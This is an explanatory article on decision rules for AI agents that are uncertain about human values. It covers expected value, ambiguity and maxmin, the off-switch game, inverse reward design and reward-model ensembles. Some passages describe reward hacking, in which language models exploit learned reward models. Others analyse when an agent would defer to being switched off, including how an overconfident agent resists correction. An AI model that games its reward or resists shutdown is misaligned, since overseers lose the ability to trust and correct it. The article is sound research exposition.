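# Decision rules for agents unsure of human values: alpha-maxmin and incomplete preferences

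## The problem of acting for people whose values are unclear

In decision theory, a decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options when their results depend on something the chooser does not know. The most familiar rule multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. This requires a measure of value and a set of probabilities. An artificial agent that works for other people may not know what those people want, and it may have too little evidence to say how likely each candidate account of their wants is. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed rival rules for such cases. Some rank options by their worst case or by a mix of their worst and best cases. Others leave two options unranked when the candidate accounts conflict about which is better.

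An agent's *principals* are the people it acts for. A mail filter usually has one, while a hospital scheduling system has many, and they may want incompatible things.

### Why an agent may not know what its principals value

An agent usually starts with its principal's past behavior, but the record tends to be short and people choose noisily. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model of this noise, called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × the choice's expected value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are partly systematic. Loss aversion, anchoring and framing push people in particular directions, so an agent that treats the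 errors as random noise can grow more confident in the wrong answer as it gets more data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer who knew exactly how a person would act in every situation still could not work out from this alone what the person wants. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which records the wants, and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Suppose someone has not deleted a file in ten years. They may want to keep everything, they may want a tidy disk but never get round to it, or they may want nothing in particular and be following a habit. All three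 explanations fit the record perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the standard solution, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. A description of someone competently pursuing a goal is about as long as a description of someone pursuing the opposite goal with perfect incompetence, and some absurd explanations are shorter than the sensible one. This half of their argument is looser than the first, because the length of a description depends on the language used, and they have to assume a "reasonable" language without being able to define one. Still, they seem right that an agent needs assumptions about how people err and cannot infer them from behaviour alone. Later work has studied particular kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) characterises how much of the reward function behaviour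 leaves undetermined when people discount the future at an uneven rate, as psychologists think they typically do.

Principals also disagree with one another, as when one member of a team wants the shared drive cleared and another wants nothing touched. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that applied alignment techniques typically combine many people's preferences into one without accounting for how contested human values are.

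Some principals also have no settled view to discover. People often construct a preference when asked for one, and they cannot compare some pairs of options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this in an assistance game, a model in which only the human knows the utility function and the machine must learn it. The paper proves that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the machine, since she may pick at random and reverse herself the next time. Developers of language models commonly collect preference data this way, by showing an annotator two answers and requiring her to prefer one. The machine cannot tell a mistake from the absence of a preference in the resulting data.

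### Risk and ambiguity

Even if the agent has reduced the possibilities to a short list, it still has to judge how likely each one is, and the evidence may not settle that either. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player chooses among bets on the color of a single ball drawn from the urn, each of which pays $100 or nothing.

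| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experiments have confirmed this pattern. No single assignment of probabilities is consistent with both preferences. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must think red is more likely than black. But preferring bet 4 to bet 3 requires thinking that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow is in both, this implies that black is more likely than red.

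A bet on red involves *risk*, because the chance of winning is known. A bet on black involves *ambiguity*, because the evidence does not fix a single probability. Many writers call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, but the label slightly misrepresents his view. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight's distinction concerned whether objective probabilities exist. He thought that people without them would still estimate a probability and act on it.

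Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes the typical choosers as reasonable people who act deliberately, and who behave as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply. This is evidence about people, and it does not show that a machine acting for them should behave the same way. A better reason to take ambiguity seriously is that the same probability can rest on different amounts of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) recounts an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about a bettor considering three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players well and knows they are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows that one player is far better but not which. Her information favors neither player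 in any of the matches, so if she had to assign a single probability, it would be one half each time. Yet it seems sensible to bet on the first match and not on the others.

An agent in the second or third situation can consider several probabilities for a possibility instead of looking for the one right number. A *credence* is the probability the agent assigns to a possibility, and the *credence set* ("credal set" in much of the literature) contains every assignment of credences that the agent treats as reasonable. For the urn, the set contains every assignment that gives red 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. Each assignment gives a bet an expected value. The lowest of these is the bet's *lower expectation* and the highest is its *upper expectation*. Bet 2's expected value ranges from $0 to about $67. Bet 1's is always about $33, because every assignment gives red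 the same credence.

If the set contains a single assignment, the agent faces ordinary risk. If it contains every possible assignment, the agent is in *complete ignorance*, and an option's lower and upper expectations are its worst and best payoffs. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, works through a case between these extremes, in which an investor chooses among company shares. One share pays 37, 25 or 23 depending on the state of the economy, and another pays 4, 96 or 1. With no evidence about the economy, their expectations range from 23 to 37 and from 1 to 96, respectively. Partial evidence narrows these ranges to 29.0 to 35.6 and 2.8 to 49.7, but the second still contains the first.

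### From unknown facts to unknown values

The theory grew up around matters of fact, such as those about balls, tennis players and economies. In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, a *state* is one way the unknown part of the world might turn out, an *outcome* is what the chooser ends up with, and an *act* assigns an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of cracking one more egg into an omelette, an act whose outcome is a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the same elements, with one true state that the chooser does not know, and quotes the remark that situations with a rule that is best in every state are "rare and uninteresting".

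Some current work on artificial agents also deals only with uncertainty about facts. In one test in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers whose chances of paying out change before every pull, so it cannot learn them. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its ignorance as a constraint on the possible probabilities and maximises its worst-case result. Its worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available result, was lower than a conventional agent's. The test involves no uncertainty about what counts as success, because a payout is always worth 1 and a miss is always worth 0.

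To apply any of this to principals, one has to let the values be the unknown. Write each candidate account of what the principal values as a utility function over outcomes, and call it a *value hypothesis*. Then treat "this hypothesis is the true one" as a possible state of the world. The columns of the payoff table now stand for value hypotheses where they used to stand for colours or economic scenarios, and the rest of the machinery carries over unchanged. If the agent knows what each option *a* will do, and u<sub>v</sub>(*a*) is the utility of the result under hypothesis *v*, then for any assignment of credences *c* in the credence set *C*:

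$$E_c(a)=\sum_v c(v)\,u_v(a),\qquad \underline{E}(a)=\min_{c\in C}E_c(a),\qquad \overline{E}(a)=\max_{c\in C}E_c(a)$$

The last two are the lower and upper expectations again.

Philosophers used this approach before anyone applied it to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes thinkers who hold that when two options are hard to compare, one is always better or they are equal, even if nobody can tell which. On that view, a chooser can model her puzzlement as not knowing which state she is in. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, examines the prospects for "uncertaintism", the broader position that people should treat doubt about morality more or less as they treat doubt about ordinary facts.

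The mathematics is straightforward, but interpreting it is harder. Savage's theory assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state, whereas here an empty disk is welcome in one state and a loss in another. One can keep the assumption by including the owner's preference in the outcome ("an empty disk, and its owner wanted one"), while Benavoli and colleagues drop it altogether. The sum also adds values from different utility functions, so it requires a common unit for them.

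Treating hypotheses about a principal's values as states of the world raises a further difficulty that a change of notation can't remove, because a state either obtains or does not. When the principal knows her own mind, the agent is uncertain about an ordinary fact, and the treatment is probably easier to accept than it is for the moral doubts that concern Sepielli. When she has no settled view, there may be no fact for the agent's credence to be about. In a divided team, several hypotheses are true at once, of different people, and a credence starts to look like a share of the vote. The agent can compute with credences in all three cases, but they don't mean the same thing in each.

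A decision rule turns the table into a ranking of the options, or at least into a choice. A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it places one above the other or ranks them as equally good. It is *incomplete* if it leaves some pair unranked, which is different from a tie. A slight improvement to one of two tied options breaks the tie, but two unranked options can stay unranked after such an improvement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who cannot rank a military career against the priesthood still cannot do so after a small increase in army pay.

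### The file example

A small example with fixed numbers lets us compare the rules. An assistant program looks after a principal's computer, and old files are filling the disk. The assistant can delete the files, archive them, or leave them where they are. Under hypothesis T the principal wants a tidy disk, and under hypothesis K the principal wants everything kept. Leaving the files alone is the baseline, worth 0 under either hypothesis. Deleting them is worth 10 under T and −6 under K. Archiving them is worth 5 under T, since the disk is tidier though the files still exist, and −1 under K, since the files are safe but take longer to reach. The payoffs are invented, so results calculated from them are not findings from the literature.

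Let *p* be the credence in T, so the credence in K is 1 − *p*. The expected value of Delete is 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6. For Archive it is 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. Both are linear in *p*, so each is lowest at one end of *p*'s range and highest at the other. The two ranges considered here are complete ignorance, where *p* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a narrower credence set, where *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7.

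| Option | Payoff under T | Payoff under K | Lower and upper expectation, complete ignorance | Lower and upper expectation, *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −6 | −6 to 10 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
| Archive | 5 | −1 | −1 to 5 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |

The narrower set matters most for Archive, whose lower expectation rises from −1 to 0.8. Under complete ignorance, the assistant cannot rule out that archiving is worse than doing nothing. Once *p* is at least 0.3, archiving has a positive expected value on every credence the assistant takes seriously, even though the principal would still lose 1 if K turned out to be true. Delete's lower expectation is negative in both cases. The expected values of Delete and Archive both increase with *p*, a relationship that their separate ranges do not show.

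The bounds 0.3 and 0.7 are invented, like the payoffs, but evidence could leave an agent with a range of values for *p*. Suppose the assistant starts at *p* = 0.5 and once sees the principal empty a similar folder that the principal could just as easily have kept. In the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, the principal would delete with probability 0.73 under T and 0.35 under K, so *p* rises to 0.67. With β = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.05, and *p* rises to 0.95. The results differ only because of β, which measures how reliably the principal chooses, and the assistant cannot estimate β from one emptied folder.

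In the table, Delete is best under T and Leave is best under K, with Archive second under both, so the agent needs a rule to choose among them. The choice of rule can change which option comes first. In an investment example, Denœux discards one share because another does at least as well in every scenario. With the same payoffs, each of the remaining four shares ranks first under at least one of five standard rules for complete ignorance.

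For each rule, then, we need to know which option it selects for the files, and whether that choice changes when complete ignorance is replaced by the narrower set. We also need to know when it selects Leave, which here means doing nothing, and whether it would have the assistant ask the principal before acting if asking took a little time or caused slight annoyance.

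## Weighing the value hypotheses by their probability

The most direct approach is to treat doubt about values like any other doubt. The agent assigns a single credence to each value hypothesis and takes the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the assistant in the file example assigns a credence of 0.6 to hypothesis T, that the principal wants a tidy disk. Then the expected value is 16 × 0.6 − 6 = 3.6 for Delete, 6 × 0.6 − 1 = 2.6 for Archive, and 0 for Leave, so the assistant deletes the files.

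Under this rule, Leave is best when the credence *p* is below 1/6, Archive is best between 1/6 and 1/2, and Delete is best above 1/2. Archive is best in the middle range because it does little harm if the principal wants everything kept. An agent following the rule can therefore act cautiously without a separate instruction to be careful.

Maximizing expected value takes account of both how likely each hypothesis is and how much is at stake under it. Except in ties, it always picks a single option, and it never picks one that another option beats under every hypothesis. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some state, that result should make no difference to which option is better. People who make the typical choices at Ellsberg's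 urn violate it, because their preference between two bets reverses when the same prize for drawing a yellow ball is added to both.

### Assistance games and the off-switch game

In AI safety, this approach is closely associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) lists his three principles for beneficial machines: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior. Assistance games formalize these principles. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes such games as ones in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff, but the machine is unsure what the human prefers.

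Slides from a talk by Russell (Future of Life Institute, 2019) give a small example. A person values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and it considers every split equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

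Two staples are worth $1.02 to her and one of each is worth $1.00, so if she thought only about her own move she would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. She does better to give up two cents and make one of each, because the robot then infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

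Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had replaced all the candidates with their average, so its uncertainty makes no difference to what it does. An assistant with *p* = 0.6 and nobody to ask deletes the files just as readily as one that is certain deletion is worth 3.6.

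The off-switch game is a simple case in which the machine can learn. A robot is considering an action that would give a human utility *U*. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting her, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

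A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when *U* is at least 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth the expected value of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference between this and the better of its other two options:

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)]-\max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

Δ cannot be negative. Deferring differs from acting at once only when *U* is negative, when it gives 0 instead of a loss, and from switching off only when *U* is positive, when it gives a gain instead of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. They compare this to the general result that free information never has negative expected value.

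Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant is unsure how much she would benefit and treats the value as uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with 60% probability, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The additional 8 is the expected loss that her refusal prevents, 0.4 × 20.

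Neth also considers an assistant that is more confident Alice will like the hotel and puts its value to her between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still asks, but it would book without asking if the question caused Alice more than half a unit of trouble.

The same calculation for the files, at *p* = 0.6, gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for proposing deletion and waiting for an answer, and 3.6 for deleting at once. So the assistant should ask unless the burden of asking on the principal exceeds 2.4. This assumes that she knows what she needs to know and answers without error. Neth, Garber and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when such assumptions do not hold, as do Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*.

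### The charge that ambiguity aversion is a bias

All of this requires a single credence, but the evidence may support only a range. Nate Soares (So8res on the forum LessWrong) discusses this problem in a dialogue with a friend he calls "Sir Percy". He argues that however unsure people feel about a probability, they eventually have to act, and then they have to use the best number they can find. If they have no reason to favor either end of the range, he thinks they should use its middle.

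The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose the assistant thinks the right value of *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Delete is worth −1.2 at 0.3 and 5.2 at 0.7, which averages to 2, the same as its value at *p* = 0.5. Expected value is linear in *p*, so only the average *p* matters. This reply works only if the agent can assign probabilities to the different values of *p*, which someone who believes in ambiguity will deny.

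Sir Percy denies it. He puts the chance that a coin landed heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and he follows maxmin, choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. Someone offers him a bet that wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Each has a lower expectation of −6 cents, so he refuses both, even though at any single credence at least one of them has a positive expected value. Percy replies that he would gladly take the two bets together, since the pair pays 10 cents however the coin landed. Soares answers that in life one opportunity often passes before the other arrives. He admits this is a weak complaint, but he rejects Percy's rule in a later post, *Knightian uncertainty*.

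The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein gave a sharper argument in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) and published it in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They ask what happens when people who make Ellsberg's choices face a sequence of decisions. In a game with his urn and $10 prizes, a player can first pay $3 to have yellow win as well. She then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on red or black.

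A player with the typical preferences plans to bet on red if she hasn't paid, because she prefers bet 1 to bet 2. If she has paid, she plans to bet on black, because she prefers bet 4 to bet 3. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the yellow prize is irrelevant, so she faces the same choice whether or not she paid. Yet if she keeps to her plans, her bet depends on whether she spent $3 that she can't get back. If she expects to abandon her plan, she may prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a rational person should find both kinds of behavior embarrassing once someone points them out.

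Soares, like Al-Najjar and Weinstein, suggests that so many people make these choices because they apply a sensible distrust of bets where it isn't warranted. People who offer bets usually expect to win them. In the lopsided tennis match, a bookmaker's offer of even odds on one player is a reason to think she is the weaker one, so someone who maximizes expected utility would turn him down too. This distrust becomes a mistake when nobody can manipulate the odds, as in a properly run experiment.

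Al-Najjar and Weinstein also cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy. In it, 96% of the subjects who correctly combined the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. The correlation is striking, although only 16% of the subjects combined the probabilities correctly. But people might dislike two-stage lotteries and ambiguous urns for the same reason without having miscalculated anything, so the result doesn't establish that ambiguity aversion is an arithmetic error.

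If the bookmaker explanation is right, it favors expected value in the file example, since nobody chose the principal's wishes to make the assistant lose. It would favor caution if someone else could plant misleading evidence about what she wants.

*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, objects that many of their arguments do not apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best place to see why a reasonable person might care about ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also limit their criticism to complete rankings that express a dislike of ambiguity. They set aside the approach of the economist Truman Bewley, which allows some pairs of options to remain unranked.

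### Where the credence comes from

Even if ambiguity aversion is a bias, the agent still needs a value for *p*. At *p* = 0.5, Delete and Archive tie at 2. At 0.49, Archive leads by 1.94 to 1.84, and at 0.51, Delete leads by 2.16 to 2.06. It is hard to imagine evidence about someone's feelings toward old files that could distinguish 0.49 from 0.51.

An expected-value theorist can fairly reply that a mistake this close to the tie loses only 0.1 in expected value. A larger mistake, such as deleting the files when the evidence supported *p* = 0.3, loses 2, the difference between Archive's 0.8 and Delete's −1.2. Whichever hypothesis is true, the principal's outcomes under the two actions differ by 5 units.

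The agent's starting credence, its *prior*, matters most when there is little evidence. For the emptied folder example with β = 0.1, the table shows how the assistant's credence in T changes from two starting points, and which option then has the highest expected value.

| Starting credence in T | After one emptied folder | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47, Archive | 0.65, Delete |
| 0.5 | 0.67, Delete | 0.81, Delete |

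After one folder, two assistants with the same evidence treat the files differently because they started with different credences. Giving every hypothesis equal credence doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how finely the assistant divides the hypotheses. Suppose it splits K into two hypotheses with the same payoffs, one that the principal keeps files for sentimental reasons and another that she may need them for her taxes. Equal credences now put T at 1/3 instead of 1/2. The expected value of Delete falls to −0.67 and that of Archive is 1, so the tie is broken even though the assistant has no new evidence.

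Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this in their *Rejoinder* (2009), granting that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Gilboa and Marinacci's *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011) surveys the alternatives that economists have developed for beliefs that no single prior can express.

The problem also affects assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one gets little done. If the human always answers correctly, the robot's prior doesn't affect whether it defers, as long as it gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. But people's answers can be misleading, and then the prior does matter. Neth argues that specifying the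 right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function, which the robot's uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

One practical response from expected-value theorists is to check how much the decision depends on the credence. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, Archive is worth at least 0.8 across that range, so the assistant can rule out Leave without settling on a number. The check doesn't decide between Archive and Delete, but it shows that this choice depends only on whether *p* is above or below one half.

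The other response is to learn more. In the table, the two assistants reach the same decision after a second emptied folder. This works only if their model of how people err is roughly right.

Asking is more direct, and the case for it depends less on the prior. For every *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, getting a reliable answer before choosing raises the expected value by at least 1.8, and by as much as 3 at *p* = 0.5. So if the act of asking lowers the expected value by less than 1.8, the assistant can conclude that it should ask without knowing which *p* in this range is right.

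If the agent can't ask, it must again choose a value for *p*. Soares's advice to take the middle of the range gives *p* = 0.5. Delete and Archive then have the same expected value, even though one could leave the principal worse off by 6 and the other by only 1.

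## Choosing the best worst case

Sir Percy's rule, maxmin, does without a single value of *p*. The agent picks the option *a* with the highest lower expectation:

$$\max_a\,\min_{c\in C}E_c(a)$$

Soares rejects this rule, but it has a long history in statistics and a precise set of axioms behind it.

### From Wald to Gilboa and Schmeidler

The statistician Abraham Wald made guarding against the worst case a general principle of statistics in the 1940s. The expected loss from a statistical procedure depends on an unknown quantity, and Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. His rule considers every possible value of that quantity, which corresponds to complete ignorance. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler extended the rule to narrower credence sets in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They proved that anyone whose preferences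 satisfy certain axioms chooses as if applying maxmin to some set of probability assignments.

Most of the axioms also belong to expected utility theory, including the requirement that the chooser be able to rank any two options. The two axioms that set maxmin apart concern cases where a coin toss decides between options.

*Uncertainty aversion* is the principle that if a chooser finds two options equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as taking either. Percy, for example, is indifferent between his two bets because each has a lower expectation of −6 cents. If he lets a second, fair coin pick the bet, he has an even chance of winning 60 cents or losing 50 however the first coin landed, so his expected gain is 5 cents. Someone who maximizes expected utility gains nothing from the toss, because its value is the average of the two bets' values.

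*Certainty independence* is the condition that mixing two options with the same sure payoff never changes which of them is better. Expected utility theory requires the ranking to survive mixing with any third option. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, Delete's lower expectation is −1.2 and Leave's is 0. If a coin toss decides between each of them and a sure payoff of 4, the lower expectations become 1.4 and 2, so Leave still ranks higher. The ranking reverses if the sure payoff is replaced with an option worth 16 under K and 0 under T. A toss between this option and Delete is worth 5 under either hypothesis, while a toss between it and Leave is worth 8 under K and 0 under T, which gives a lower expectation of 2.4. The third option hedges Delete because it has value only under K, where Delete loses. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the usual axiom so that a chooser could value this kind of hedge.

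Maxmin also yields the choices people typically make with Ellsberg's urn, because the worst-case expectation is higher for bet 1 than for bet 2, and higher for bet 4 than for bet 3.

The theorem derives the set from a person's preferences. But anyone building an agent has to choose the set first, and the axioms don't determine how large it should be.

### How much depends on the set

In the file example, Leave has the highest lower expectation under complete ignorance, so the assistant leaves the files alone. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, Archive has the highest, so the assistant archives them. The choice changes because the set of probabilities is narrower, while the payoffs and the rule stay the same.

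Delete and Archive both do worst at the lowest *p* in the set, so here maxmin gives the same answer as maximizing expected value at that *p*. The earlier thresholds of 1/6 and 1/2 therefore apply to the lowest *p*, and the top of the range makes no difference. An assistant that considers everything from 0.1 to 0.99 does nothing, and one that considers only 0.3 to 0.31 archives. (No single credence reproduces the rule when options do worst at different ends, as Percy's bets do.)

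A set can also be so large that the rule stops distinguishing between options. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that don't know how their environment works. They note that if any prior is allowed, the worst one may make every reward zero, so no policy beats any other. They therefore use minimax regret. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the same problem with unknown values. If nothing constrains the reward function, every policy that ever takes an unfamiliar step looks equally bad.

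If the files example also includes a hypothesis under which the principal resents whatever the assistant does, with a value of −100 for all three options, the options tie under complete ignorance. To break the tie, someone has to decide that this hypothesis is too silly to include, and that decision looks a lot like choosing a prior.

### The case for caution about values

If the assistant leaves the files and the principal turns out to have wanted a tidy disk, it can delete them next week, but it can't restore files it has already deleted. Permanence alone doesn't favor maxmin, since an expected-value agent can count a permanent loss as a larger one. But the larger the loss, the more harm a small error in the credence can do.

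Suppose the files include irreplaceable records, so that deleting them is worth −600 under K instead of −6. Delete then has a higher expected value than Archive only if *p* is above about 0.992. An assistant that settles on 0.995 when the evidence supports 0.98 will delete the files, which has an expected value about 7 units lower than archiving them. With the original payoffs, an error of that size around the point where Delete overtakes Archive lowered expected value by at most about 0.15. An assistant that keeps the whole range from 0.98 to 0.995, because it can't tell which value is right, and applies maxmin to it will archive the files.

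The other argument is that an agent searching through many options with an imperfect model of someone's values tends to choose one that the model overrates, and a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is right on average, the agent will choose the option with the largest positive error, which will appear to be worth about 2.5, or about 3.9 if there are 10,000 options.

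When the errors lie in a learned model of what people want, researchers call the result *reward hacking*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a tension in the method, which estimates an objective from data and then optimizes it. The symptoms in language models include repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers, which the learned model scores highly but people dislike.

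Expected-value theorists can correctly reply that a good prior already discounts estimates that look too good, but that prior has to be accurate about the unusual options on which the agent has the least data. Ranking options by a lower bound penalizes those the agent understands poorly, and it seems easier to recognize that an option is poorly understood than to judge how much its estimate is inflated. I would not put too much weight on this argument, though, because the lower bound can also be wrong.

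Both arguments are separate from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles with known odds. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train systems to prefer $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. That preference concerns how much the system values extra resources.

### Planning for the worst reward function

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the worst-case rule to a robot whose designer may have left something out of its reward function. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass, and she writes the reward function with maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass in mind. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava.

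The robot treats the reward function she wrote as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that the better a function would have made it behave on the maps she had in mind, by her true standards, the more likely she was to write that function. This is the Boltzmann model again, with writing the reward function as the noisy choice. Those maps had no lava, so a function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behavior there, and the robot can't rule out either.

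It draws a sample of reward functions from the resulting distribution and looks for the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In the experiments, this method kept the robot off the lava far more reliably than following the written function literally. The method still helped in a harder version where the robot had no lava sensor and perceived each square as a list of 50 numbers. It did less well when the designer's function relied on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target. All the experiments used small simulated grids and simple reward functions.

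The robot can apply the worst case to a whole route or to each step separately, a choice that matters for maxmin generally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version worked much better. In that version, one sampled reward function that heavily penalizes lava is enough to keep the robot away from it, whereas the whole-route version needs one function that captures the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. However, the step-by-step version can use a different function at each step, so the robot may guard against combinations of values that nobody holds.

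The other detail is the zero point. Adding a constant to one reward function changes nothing about which behavior that function favors, and it never changes which option has the highest expected value. It can change what maxmin picks. Take the files under complete ignorance and add 6 to every payoff under K:

| Option | Payoff under T | Payoff under K, original | Payoff under K, plus 6 | Worst case, original | Worst case, shifted |
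|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Archive | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant now archives the files instead of leaving them. Scoring Leave as 0 under both hypotheses was a substantive choice. It means that under complete ignorance the assistant will act only if, under every hypothesis, the action does no worse than leaving the files. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their robot. Scoring the starting position as zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. They got the best results by scoring the typical behavior from the training maps as zero, and they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

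They also admit that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, cite evidence that maxmin can be too pessimistic about policies. They instead optimize a blend of the average and the worst tail of the distribution.

### Reward models that vote on an answer

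Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of answers to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. They then train the language model to score well, or have it write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Each member is in effect a value hypothesis, and scoring an answer by the lowest rating any member gives it is maxmin under complete ignorance about which member is right.

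Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five models.

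When a single reward model picked the best of up to 12,500 answers per question, true quality rose at first and then fell as the number of answers grew. It didn't fall under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did under the average when the labels were noisy. Final quality improved over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). Coste and colleagues report such gains for the average as well as the two cautious rules, so the gains can't all be due to taking the minimum.

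Training the language model against the minimum score reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model removed it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to do this, and it noticeably lowered performance.

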